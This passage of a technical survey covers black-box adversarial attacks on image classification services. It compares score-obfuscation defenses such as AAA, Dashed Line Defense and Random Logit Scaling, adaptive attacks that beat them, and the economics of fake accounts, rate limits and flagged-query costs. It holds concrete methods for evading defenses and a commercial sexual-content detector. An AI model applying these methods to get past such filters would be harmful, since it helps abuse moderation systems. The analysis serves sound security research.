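PredCoin, the defense by Guo and colleagues described earlier, also singles out suspicious queries, but it randomizes the label instead of the image. Its coin toss is the worst case for the calculation above, because if half of the signs are wrong, 1 − 2e is zero and the attacker can't find the direction no matter how many nudges they try.

The second network, which flags the queries, receives only the model's three highest scores, in descending order, so it probably relies largely on how uncertain the model is. That may be why PredCoin lowered accuracy by 6.31 percentage points on ImageNet, where the model is often uncertain about legitimate images, but by only 1.16 on CIFAR-10. Its protection also varied by dataset. After 50,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's images were a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.122 from the originals, compared with 0.006 without PredCoin. On CIFAR-10,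 the median with PredCoin was 0.043, so more than half of the images were still within the usual budget of 0.05.

An attacker can also exploit the coin toss. If a query is flagged, the chance that k identical copies all get the same label is (1/2)^(k−1), or 1 in 16 for five copies. Mixed labels reveal which queries the second network flags, so the attacker can move the image towards that network's boundary instead of the classifier's. Once the image is flagged, the service returns a wrong label half the time. Guo and colleagues found that five or more copies defeated the original PredCoin, although the resulting images worked only about 50% of the time.

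They responded by removing the randomness. The modified version adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and swaps the label of a flagged query only if the last digit of the sum is even. Identical images now always get the same label, and repeating queries no longer worked in their tests. The change lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. An attacker could presumably make the labels vary again by changing each copy very slightly, since almost any change alters the last digit.

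### Repeats on a service that tracks queries

Averaging is much harder when the provider also tracks queries. In defense of PredCoin, Guo and colleagues point out that exact copies are the easiest pattern for a stateful detector to catch. The detector can compare images before the service adds noise. If the service answers a repeated image with the stored result, every copy returns the same noisy score, so averaging can't remove the noise.

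Even when each account has its own store, as in the 2019 detector, an attacker who left each account after 50 queries would need 32 accounts to make the 1,600 queries for a single comparison. Fu and colleagues point out more generally that detection limits how many queries an attacker can make, so a tactic that wastes queries becomes less attractive.

Larger steps, by contrast, help against both defenses. A step of 0.01 was enough to get NES past Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in 2023. Noise of 0.02 is twice that step, so by the straight-line calculation, the variance of each probe is 1 + 2 × 2² = 9 times what it would be without noise. The attacker therefore needs about nine times as many probes for an equally good gradient estimate, which is still far fewer than averaging at the original step size would take.

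## Returning misleading scores with the correct label

A provider can avoid the wrong labels that noise can cause by leaving the image unchanged and altering the model's scores without changing the top class. If the altered scores reverse the order of two images' margins, the attacker keeps the worse image and discards the better one.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defense of this kind, known as AAA. Its first author, Sizhe Chen, is not the Chen of the 2019 detector. AAA works on logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities in a final step. In this section, the margin is the gap between the two highest logits, so it can be much larger than 1. With two classes, a margin of 5 corresponds to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin by taking the natural logarithm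 of the ratio between the two highest.

The simpler version, AAA-linear, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each:

observed margin = 2 × floor(L/τ) × τ + τ − L

Here L is the true margin, and floor rounds down to a whole number. Chen and colleagues set τ to 6. A true margin of 5 then gives an observed margin of 0 + 6 − 5 = 1. If the attacker finds a better image with a true margin of 4, the observed margin rises to 2, so a standard attack rejects it.

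The reported margins are still in the correct order from one interval to the next. A true margin of 7 appears as 11 and one of 5.9 appears as 0.1, so an attack that starts at 7 can move into the lowest interval. But it then gets stuck near the top of that interval, because images with lower true margins have higher reported margins until the true margin turns negative and the label changes. The attacker would have to cross almost the whole interval in one step.

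### Accuracy and calibration

Reducing a margin of 5 to 1 is a large change for an honest customer, because with two classes it lowers the top probability from 99.3% to 73.1%. AAA therefore adjusts the logits in 100 small steps towards both the misleading margin and a well-calibrated top probability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence.

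Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear against the Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Defense | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Under attack | Calibration error | ImageNet: accuracy | Under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 77.1% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
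| Noise added to images | 91.1% | 49.2% | 6.3% | 75.3% | 50.5% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 66.3% | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| AAA-linear | 94.8% | 80.6% | 2.5% | 77.2% | 62.5% | 4.3% |

AAA-linear did best under attack on both datasets. It improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and added about 0.15 milliseconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the attack made almost no progress after the first 100 queries, with accuracy falling only from 81.4% to 80.6% by 2,500 queries.

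Calibration error is an average over groups of images, so it can improve even if individual scores change a lot. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, added up how much a later version of AAA changed the class probabilities. The total averaged 0.28 but reached 1.60 for one image, out of a possible 2.

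### Keeping the images that look worse

An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can reverse the rule and keep only images that raise the observed margin. In the example, the true margin then falls from 5 (observed as 1) to 4 (observed as 2), then to 3, 2 and 1, until the label changes.

Chen and colleagues tested this attack themselves, along with one that searches in both directions. With 100 queries on CIFAR-10, the reversed attack lowered accuracy to 57.3% and the two-way attack to 62.9%, compared with 81.4% for the standard attack. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakness was discovered through reviewers' comments.

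Chen and colleagues responded with AAA-sine, which replaces the sudden jumps between intervals with a smooth wave. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

observed margin = L + 0.7 × τ × sin(2πL/τ)

These are the observed margins for τ = 6:

| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

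As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the observed margin falls until the true margin is about 4.3, rises until the true margin is about 1.7, and then falls again. An attacker who always tries to lower the observed margin gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, and one who always tries to raise it can't get the true margin below about 1.7. In the 100-query test, accuracy was 78.3% under the standard attack and at least 76.4% under the two adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues concluded that AAA-sine misleads both kinds of attacker.

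### Alternating between the two rules

In 2026, two groups defeated AAA-sine in nearly the same way. The attacker tries to lower the observed margin until a set number of candidates in a row have failed, then tries to raise it until that stops working too, and keeps alternating. The first phase brings the true margin down to about 4.3, the second can bring it to 1.7, and the third can take it below zero. The second phase may instead raise the true margin, because at 4.3 the observed margin rises in both directions. The attacker then has to repeat part of the search.

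Fu and colleagues tested the alternating attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. The attack switched direction after 23 failures in a row. On WideResNet-50, accuracy with AAA-linear was 73.4% under the standard Square Attack but only 22.2% under the alternating version. With AAA-sine, it fell from 52.4% to 36.8%. AAA-linear probably did worse because raising the observed margin always lowers the true margin within an interval. Alternating also helps the attack cross into the next interval. For example, lowering the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9 drops the observed margin from 11.9 to 0.1, and the attack accepts that step only when it is trying to lower the observed margin.

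Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack. They tested it against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 queries. Changing direction after ten failures raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but it also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946, so AAA-sine still slowed the attacker considerably. Fu and colleagues' attack may have done less damage to AAA-sine partly because it was limited to 2,500 queries.

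The 2022 tests were very unlikely to reveal this weakness because they stopped after 100 queries, which gave an attack little chance to get stuck and change direction several times.

### Dashed Line Defense

The alternating attack works because AAA's curves are smooth over long stretches, so a rule that works for one step usually works for the next. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to remove these stretches, and presented it at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. DLD also divides the margins into intervals, but it has two formulas, or branches, for each interval. If b is the bottom of the interval and r = L − b is the true margin's height above it, the observed margin is one of these:

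- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h) × r
- lower branch: b + hτ − h × r

An image that is better for the attacker has a lower observed margin on the upper branch, as it would without a defense, but a higher one on the lower branch. DLD divides each interval into 50 strips and alternates between the branches from strip to strip. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each strip is 0.12 wide. In the lowest interval, the observed margin is 1.8 + 0.7r on the upper branch and 1.8 − 0.3r on the lower branch.

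Suppose an attacker starts at a true margin of 4.9 and tries four candidates in turn:

| True margin | Branch | Observed margin | Standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | upper | 5.23 | starts here |
| 4.4 | upper | 4.88 | keeps it |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 | keeps it |
| 2.9 | upper | 3.83 | rejects it |
| 5.0 | lower | 0.30 | keeps it |

The third candidate is much better than the second but looks worse because it lies on the lower branch. The fourth is worse than the starting image, but the attack keeps it. Trying to raise the observed margin instead doesn't reliably help. The attacker would then accept the candidate at 2.9, which lies on the upper branch, where raising the observed margin leads away from the goal.

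### The theorem and its assumptions

Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the standard attack can succeed, even with unlimited queries. The proof concerns a variant of DLD that chooses the branch at random for each query, with probability p for the upper one. It makes three assumptions:

- The original image has a true margin of at least τ.
- Each candidate lies within a fixed distance of the current image.
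- The model is stable enough that a change of this size moves the margin by less than some amount c.

The probability of success is then at most

p^floor((τ − c)/c)

The attack needs at least that many steps to get through the last interval, and each must land on the upper branch, because a single step onto the lower branch traps it. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and c = 1, the limit on the attack's chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The limit rises to 50% with c = 3 and 100% with c = 6, so the theorem guarantees no protection against large steps.

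The Square Attack takes large steps, especially at the start. In Fu and colleagues' own test, the standard Square Attack fooled a WideResNet-50 protected by the random variant on 29.8% of images. This is far above 3%, so for many of these images, either the margin started below 6 or a single step could change it by more than 1.

The second theorem shows that in the alternating attack, the attacker has to change direction at least 2 × floor((τ − 2c)/c) × p(1 − p) times on average. This is a weak guarantee, since it is only two changes for τ = 6, c = 1 and p = 0.5.

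Fu and colleagues don't recommend using the random variant, because an attacker can send the same image until two different margins come back. The larger margin must be from the upper branch, which always ranks images correctly. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely, but the correct average is three, since each query after the first has a 50% chance of returning the other margin. The ordinary version of DLD always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

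### A worst tested result of 60.9%

Fu and colleagues tested DLD with four versions of the Square Attack. One used the standard rule and one alternated direction. A third accepted worse-looking candidates half of the time. The fourth used simulated annealing, a search method that accepts many worse-looking candidates at first and becomes stricter over time. The table gives WideResNet-50's accuracy under each:

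| Version of the attack | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting half of the worse-looking candidates | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The alternating attack that beat AAA had almost no effect on DLD. DLD's lowest accuracy was 60.9%, under simulated annealing, while AAA-sine's lowest was 36.8% and AAA-linear's was 22.2%. Fu and colleagues compare attack and defense to a game in which each side chooses its best strategy, and describe 60.9% as the equilibrium.

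But simulated annealing is a weak attack here because of its settings. It left even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack. The probability of accepting a candidate that looks worse by d is exp(−d/T), where T starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per step. When d is 1, the attack accepts the candidate 96% of the time at first and still 84% of the time after 500 steps, so for much of the run it moves almost at random. DLD's worst result is only 2.8 percentage points better than no defense under the same attack, so it doesn't show how well DLD would work against a good adaptive attack.

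The same people designed the defense and all three adaptive attacks. They chose settings that favoured the attacker, but the attacks only change which candidates the attacker accepts, and none of them estimates the true margin.

### Undoing the distortion

An attacker who knows DLD's settings could recover the true margin from the observed one. The two branches never produce the same values, so the attacker can tell which branch an answer comes from, although Fu and colleagues write that this is impossible. With h = 0.3, the lower branch gives an observed margin in the bottom 30% of an interval, and the upper branch gives one in the top 70%. In the example, an observed margin of 0.60 is below 1.8, so it must come from the lower branch, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. An observed margin of 4.88 is above 1.8, so it must come from the upper branch, and the true margin is (4.88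 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.4.

Each observed margin therefore corresponds to exactly one true margin. An attacker with exact scores could convert every observed margin back to the true one and run the ordinary Square Attack as if there were no defense. AAA-linear is even easier to undo, because applying its formula a second time returns the true margin.

The attacker would need to know τ and h, but could probably estimate them by gradually fading one picture into another and noting where the observed margin jumps. A provider could make the conversion less exact by rounding the scores, or could change the settings from time to time. Fu and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, so we don't know how well it would work.

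### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues published a random alternative, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. For each query, RLS draws a new positive number m, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies all of the image's logits by it. Because m is positive, the classes stay in the same order and the label doesn't change.

Suppose the attacker's current image has a true margin of 1.0 and a better candidate has 0.8. If the defense multiplies the first margin by m = 2 and the second by m = 6, the attacker sees 2.0 and 4.8 and rejects the better image. With m between 0.5 and 10, this happens about 39% of the time. The Square Attack also compares each candidate with the lowest margin observed so far, so after one query with a very small m, it accepts hardly any later candidates.

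Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. SignHunter, another score-based attack, looks for the best sign of each change rather than its size.

| Defense | Square Attack: success | SignHunter: success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| AAA-sine | 57.2% | 41.0% |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 59.6% | 24.5% |
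| RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 48.5% | 21.4% |

With the wider range, successful Square Attacks took an average of only 14 queries. Most of these images were probably so easy to fool that one of the first patterns worked, and no change to the scores could have prevented that.

RLS doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the scores less useful. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one, while AAA-sine lowered it to 2.2%. With the wider range, m is above 10 in 99% of queries. An image with two plausible classes and a true margin of 1 would then nearly always get a top probability above 99.99% instead of 73%, so the customer would learn little more than the label.

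### Averaging, and a multiplier that cancels out

Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS against one adaptive attack, the averaging described in the previous section. The table lists the Square Attack's success rates on CIFAR-10. The first three rows come from a test on 2,000 images and the rest from a test on 1,000.

| Copies of each image | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% |
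| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% |

With up to ten copies, RLS was fairly effective, and the wider range gave more protection. With 25 or more, the attack succeeded on most images, and the wider range was no longer consistently better. Successful attacks with 100 copies took an average of 2,000 to 2,200 queries. RLS still stopped more attacks than noise added to images did, at every number of copies.

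Dashtbani and colleagues also argue that RLS provides genuine robustness, citing the standard attack's gain of only about two percentage points when they raised its limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries. But in the same test, the attack's success rate against AAA-sine rose about as little, from 44.5% to 46.2%, and the Pendulum attack reached 81.4% against that defense. A success rate that stops rising may therefore reflect only the limits of the particular attack.

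Averaging may also be an unnecessarily slow way to attack RLS. The same m multiplies every logit, so it cancels out when the attacker divides one gap between logits by another. Take an image with logits of 6 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for "bird". The gap between first and second is 1 and the gap between first and third is 4, a ratio of 0.25. If m is 8, the logits become 48, 40 and 16, and the ratio is still 8/32 = 0.25. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the true margin does, so an attacker could try to lower the ratio instead of the margin, using one query per image.

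In Dashtbani and colleagues' setup, the service returns the scaled logits, so the attacker could calculate the ratio directly. If the service returned probabilities, their logarithms would give the same ratio, except when m is so large that the smaller probabilities round to zero. The paper doesn't test this attack. The attack wouldn't work on a model with only two classes, because there is no second gap to compare.

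### Changing the direction of the gradient

AAA and DLD calculate the observed margin from the true margin alone, and RLS does the same apart from a random factor. Wherever this function is smooth, the image change that most affects the true margin also most affects the observed margin. The defense can hide whether the true margin is rising or falling, but the attacker still searches along the line where it changes most.

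In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote RLS, proposed Gradient Confusion Defense. For each query, it calculates how every logit depends on the pixels, then searches for altered probabilities that would make the attacker's estimated gradient point away from the true one. They prove that if the angle between the two gradients is θ, a very small random step that helps according to one will hurt according to the other with probability θ/180°. In ten runs of the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the angle averaged 25° to 28°, which would mislead the attacker about 15% of the time. With AAA-sine, it settled at 8° to 10°.

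With up to 1,000 queries, the Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images against Gradient Confusion, compared with 43.4% against AAA-sine and 47.3% against RLS. But on an ImageNet vision transformer, it succeeded more often against Gradient Confusion (33.8%) than against AAA-sine (26.7%). Gradient Confusion also changed each image's probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as AAA-sine and above the nominal limit of 0.5. For adaptive attacks, Javeri and colleagues used averaging and the Pendulum attack, which suit RLS and AAA better than Gradient Confusion, because it always gives the same answer to the same query and changes the gradient's direction.

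### The label is still correct

None of these defenses affects an attacker who ignores the scores. Fu and colleagues state that DLD does not change the decision boundary and neither helps nor hinders hard-label attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues state the same limitation for RLS.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledged this in 2022, but they considered hard-label attacks too slow to matter. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 2,500 queries, a hard-label attack called RamBo left an undefended model with 94.1% accuracy, while the Square Attack left it with 0.3%. Dashtbani and colleagues still describe hard-label attacks as needing thousands of queries.

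That is no longer true of untargeted attacks. DPAttack, a hard-label attack from January 2026, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries at a perturbation budget of 0.05. Against RLS on the same type of model, the Square Attack succeeded on only 48.5% to 59.6% of images with the same perturbation budget and 10,000 queries. The two tests used different images, but the gap is large enough that an attacker facing RLS would probably do better with DPAttack, which ignores the scores.

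Like rounded scores, misleading scores can't protect a model better than returning only the label. They are useful mainly to a provider whose customers need scores, and AAA can supply scores that are well calibrated on average.

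## Query prices, account bans and rate limits

Most of the defenses so far slow an attacker down without making the attack impossible. That may be enough if the attack costs more than it earns. Chen and colleagues took this view in 2019, when they measured their account-banning detector by the number of accounts an attacker would use up per adversarial example.

Suppose an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker earns V each time the finished adversarial example is used. If it is used n times, the attack pays when

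n × V > C / p

The main attraction of the economic approach is that a provider can raise C with prices, bans and limits without knowing how to make the model itself robust, which nobody has found a reliable way to do.

Raising the cost of an attack works better against an attacker who needs a new adversarial example for every fraud than against one who distributes a single example widely. An attack that costs $100 is a bad deal for someone who gains 50 cents from a single use, but it breaks even after 200 uses, and a spammer can post the same doctored advertisement thousands of times. The provider can limit reuse by blocking copies of a picture, but only after someone reports it. A general image-labelling service also can't easily tell how much each successful use is worth to an attacker, because it doesn't know what its customers' filters protect.

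### What the queries cost

Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* gives every customer 1,000 free label requests a month. Further requests cost $1.50 per 1,000, or $1.00 per 1,000 above five million a month. At these prices, the 14,720 queries that the Boundary Attack needed in 2019 would cost about $21. DPAttack, the label-only attack from 2026, needed a median of 21 queries on this service, so the free allowance would cover attacks on roughly 47 pictures a month.

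Evading a detector adds little to the cost of an attack. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* estimates the added cost of OARS, the attack that learns from refused queries, assuming prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. For NES on CIFAR-10, the number of queries rose from about 900 to 1,500, which added less than $1. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

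These figures leave out failed attempts. HopSkipJump with OARS took 27,620 queries (about $41) per success against Blacklight on ImageNet, but it succeeded on only half of the images. If every failure used the full allowance of 100,000 queries, each success would cost about $190 with failures included. An attacker who gave up sooner on difficult images would pay less.

To make a 21-query attack cost $100, a provider would have to charge $4.76 per query, over 3,000 times Google's price. A customer with a million photographs to label would then pay about $4.8 million instead of $1,500. Many targets can't use prices as a defense, such as social networks, which check uploaded pictures for free.

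### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a given time. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 14,720 queries takes 15 days with one account and one day with 15 accounts. The accounts can take turns, so the attack can still base each query on the previous answer.

Commercial limits are much looser than this. Google Cloud allows 1,800 label requests a minute, so the same attack could finish in about eight minutes if the attacker's software kept up. Google describes its quotas as a way to share resources fairly and reduce spikes in use. Each project has its own quota.

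A limit of 1,000 queries a day would harm honest heavy users far more than Google's limit. Labelling a million photographs would take 1,000 days, compared with a little over nine hours at Google's limit. The provider can make exceptions, and Google reviews requests for higher quotas, but an approved account then becomes more valuable to an attacker who can buy or steal it.

Rate limits help against attacks that need huge numbers of queries. The targeted label-only attack of 2018 took a median of 2.7 million queries, which at 1,000 a day per account would take more than seven years with one account but 27 days with 100. Extra accounts don't shorten the three years that Li and colleagues estimated for an attack on Blacklight, because Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts. A daily limit would slow DPAttack only if it were below about 20 queries, and even then the typical attack would only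 run into a second day.

### The price of a fake account

Bans and rate limits both depend on accounts being hard to get. The best evidence on the price of accounts comes from markets that sell phone verifications. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

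In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

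Applied to the 2019 detector, these prices give the following totals, not counting the queries themselves:

| Attack | Accounts used | US phone numbers | Japanese phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with auto-encoder, 2019 | 97 | $25 | $478 |
| HopSkipJump, 2023 | 21 | $5 | $104 |
| Square Attack, 2023 | 2 | $0.52 | $10 |

An attacker would normally pick the cheapest country, unless the service accepts only local numbers. Some verifications also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. If the vendor with the 21% success rate charged for failures, the totals would be nearly five times as high.

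A paid image service may require a credit card as well as a phone number to open an account. Prices for better accounts vary widely. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found a shop asking between £5 and €300 for Google Ads accounts with a high trust rating. At €300 each, the 21 accounts for HopSkipJump would cost €6,300. This is only a rough guide to what a stricter check might add to an attacker's costs, because it uses an asking price for advertising accounts. Another shop offered TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name check, so even an identity check doesn't stop attackers from buying accounts.

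### When some queries cost more than others

So far, every query has had the same price. On a service that filters forbidden content, the answer itself affects the cost. A user who uploads a harmless holiday picture pays nothing, but one who uploads a picture that the filter recognises as pornography may lose the account. In Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, a query counts as "flagged" if the model classifies it as forbidden, whether or not the service also compares queries with earlier ones. They measure an attack by

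cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure because they work close to the decision boundary, where about half of the queries fall on the forbidden side. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original image's class as the forbidden one. OPT is an older attack that measures the distance to the boundary in many directions. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255:

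| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Score-based attacks would fare even worse. They usually start from the forbidden image and lower its score step by step, so nearly every query before the last is flagged.

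### Searching a line from the safe side

Label-only attacks often need to find where the label changes on the line between a harmless-looking image and the forbidden one. Binary search finds this point with the fewest queries, but about half of them are flagged. The paper's title compares a flagged query to a broken egg in a well-known puzzle, where the task is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the solution is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

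Suppose the line has 100 positions, position 0 is the harmless-looking end, and the model flags everything from position 64 onwards. The last column assumes that an unflagged query costs 1 and a flagged query costs 9:

| Search | Positions queried | Unflagged | Flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 50, 75, 62, 68, 65, 63, 64 | 3 | 4 | 39 |
| One position at a time | 1 to 64 | 63 | 1 | 72 |
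| Two stages | 10, 20, … 70, then 61 to 64 | 9 | 2 | 27 |

The slow search has the fewest flagged queries, but it is worthwhile only if a flagged query is very expensive. The two-stage search is a compromise that leads to one more flagged query.

With RayS, an attacker can often avoid making any flagged queries in this search. The attacker only needs to know that a new direction is better than the old one, so they can stop once the distance has fallen to 90% of its previous value, before reaching the boundary.

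The direction estimates in HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are harder to adapt, because each random nudge requires a separate yes-or-no query with an even chance of being flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced HopSkipJump's estimate with OPT's, which measures a distance along each random direction. This takes far more queries, but a slow search along each direction measures the distance precisely with only one flagged query.

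### Savings and extra queries

The next table shows the results of the slow searches on ImageNet. The "after" figures are calculated from the ratios in the paper. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the ratio of a flagged query's cost to an unflagged query's cost above which switching to the slow search is cheaper overall.

| Attack | Flagged: before | Flagged: after | Unflagged: before | Unflagged: after | Break-even ratio |
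|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 103 | 84 | 287 | 1.4 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 686 | 4,756 | 1.7 million | 390 |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | 953 | 611 | 799 | 1.1 million | 3,300 |

For RayS, the change is almost always worthwhile. With a two-stage search and early stopping, it cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged ones by 8%. HopSkipJump, however, needs more than a million extra unflagged queries to avoid about 340 flagged ones.

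To judge whether that is worthwhile, Debenedetti and colleagues checked the published rules of two platforms in 2023. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in one album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. HopSkipJump's break-even point lies within that range, so it isn't clear whether the slower version would lower an attacker's total cost.

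They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures and allowing changes of up to 32/255, which are visible. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The adapted version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The detector didn't penalise flagged queries, but if an account were banned after seven flags, ordinary RayS would use up 25 accounts and the adapted version 12. At $0.08 per account, the University of Cambridge's average price for a Meta verification, the adapted version would save about a dollar. At €300 per account, it would save €3,900.

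*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then block the attacker or bring in a human reviewer. This is a fair criticism of the ℓ2 attacks, but 79 flagged queries spread over 12 accounts would be harder to notice. A stateful detector might be a bigger obstacle. A search that moves along a line in a thousand tiny steps produces the near-copies that Blacklight looks for, and Debenedetti and colleagues didn't try to evade such detectors.

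### Attacks for any cost ratio

The 2023 attacks mostly treat unflagged queries as free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, show why this can be a mistake. For every 100 flagged queries, the adapted HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged ones. On X, 100 violations would use up about 10 accounts, while making a million posts in one day would take about 400 accounts, at 2,400 posts each. Over a month, 14 accounts would be enough.

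Salmani and colleagues change two parts of an attack to suit a ratio c*, the cost of a flagged query divided by that of an unflagged one. The attacker chooses the value of c*.

The first change is to the line search, where the attacker queries a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way along the remaining interval from the safe end, instead of the middle. With c* = 1 this is binary search, and as c* grows the search approaches the one-position-at-a-time search. In the example above, with c* = 9, the attacker moves a tenth of the remaining distance each time, rounded up. The queries go to positions 10, 19, 28, 36, 43, 49, 55, 60 and 64, where the first flag appears, and then to 61, 62 and 63. The 11 unflagged queries and one flagged query cost 20 in total, compared with 27 for the two-stage search and 39 for binary search. When Salmani and colleagues set c* to 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times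 as much as their search.

The second change keeps HopSkipJump's efficient direction estimate, which the 2023 version had given up. The attacker first moves a little way from the boundary into the safe region and sends the random nudges from there. Fewer of them are flagged, and each flagged one counts for more in the average. If 90 of 100 nudges are unflagged, each of those gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged one gets −0.9, so that the two groups balance. With c* = 100, the batch costs 90 + 10 × 100 = 1,090, while an even split at the boundary would cost 5,050. Moving too far makes the answers uninformative, so the attacker calculates the distance that should give the most accurate direction for a given cost. This calculation assumes that the boundary is nearly flat nearby.

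The changes were tested on 500 ImageNet images. The results are median ℓ2 distances from the original image for one of the models, and smaller is better. The budget counts each unflagged query as 1. SurFree doesn't estimate a direction, so only its search changes.

| Cost ratio c* | Total budget | HopSkipJump: ordinary | HopSkipJump: adapted | SurFree: ordinary | SurFree: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
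| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 4.09 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 5.19 | 3.52 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 17.49 | 7.59 |

The modifications hardly help HopSkipJump at low ratios, but they roughly halve the size of its perturbations at ratios of 100 and 1,000. Salmani and colleagues also compared their attacks with the 2023 version of HopSkipJump at ratios of 10,000 and above, where that version should do best. Their attacks still found smaller perturbations for the same cost, even when only flagged queries counted toward the cost.

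### Choosing a ban threshold

The provider's rules largely determine the cost ratio. If an account can make L posts a day and survives k violations, an attack that lasts T days has a ratio of about L × T / k. With X's limit of 2,400 posts a day and ten violations, the ratio is 240 for a one-day attack and 7,200 for a month-long one. Lowering the posting limit would hinder an attack that relies on a million harmless-looking posts, but would do almost nothing against the adapted RayS, which needs only about 20 unflagged posts from each of its 12 accounts.

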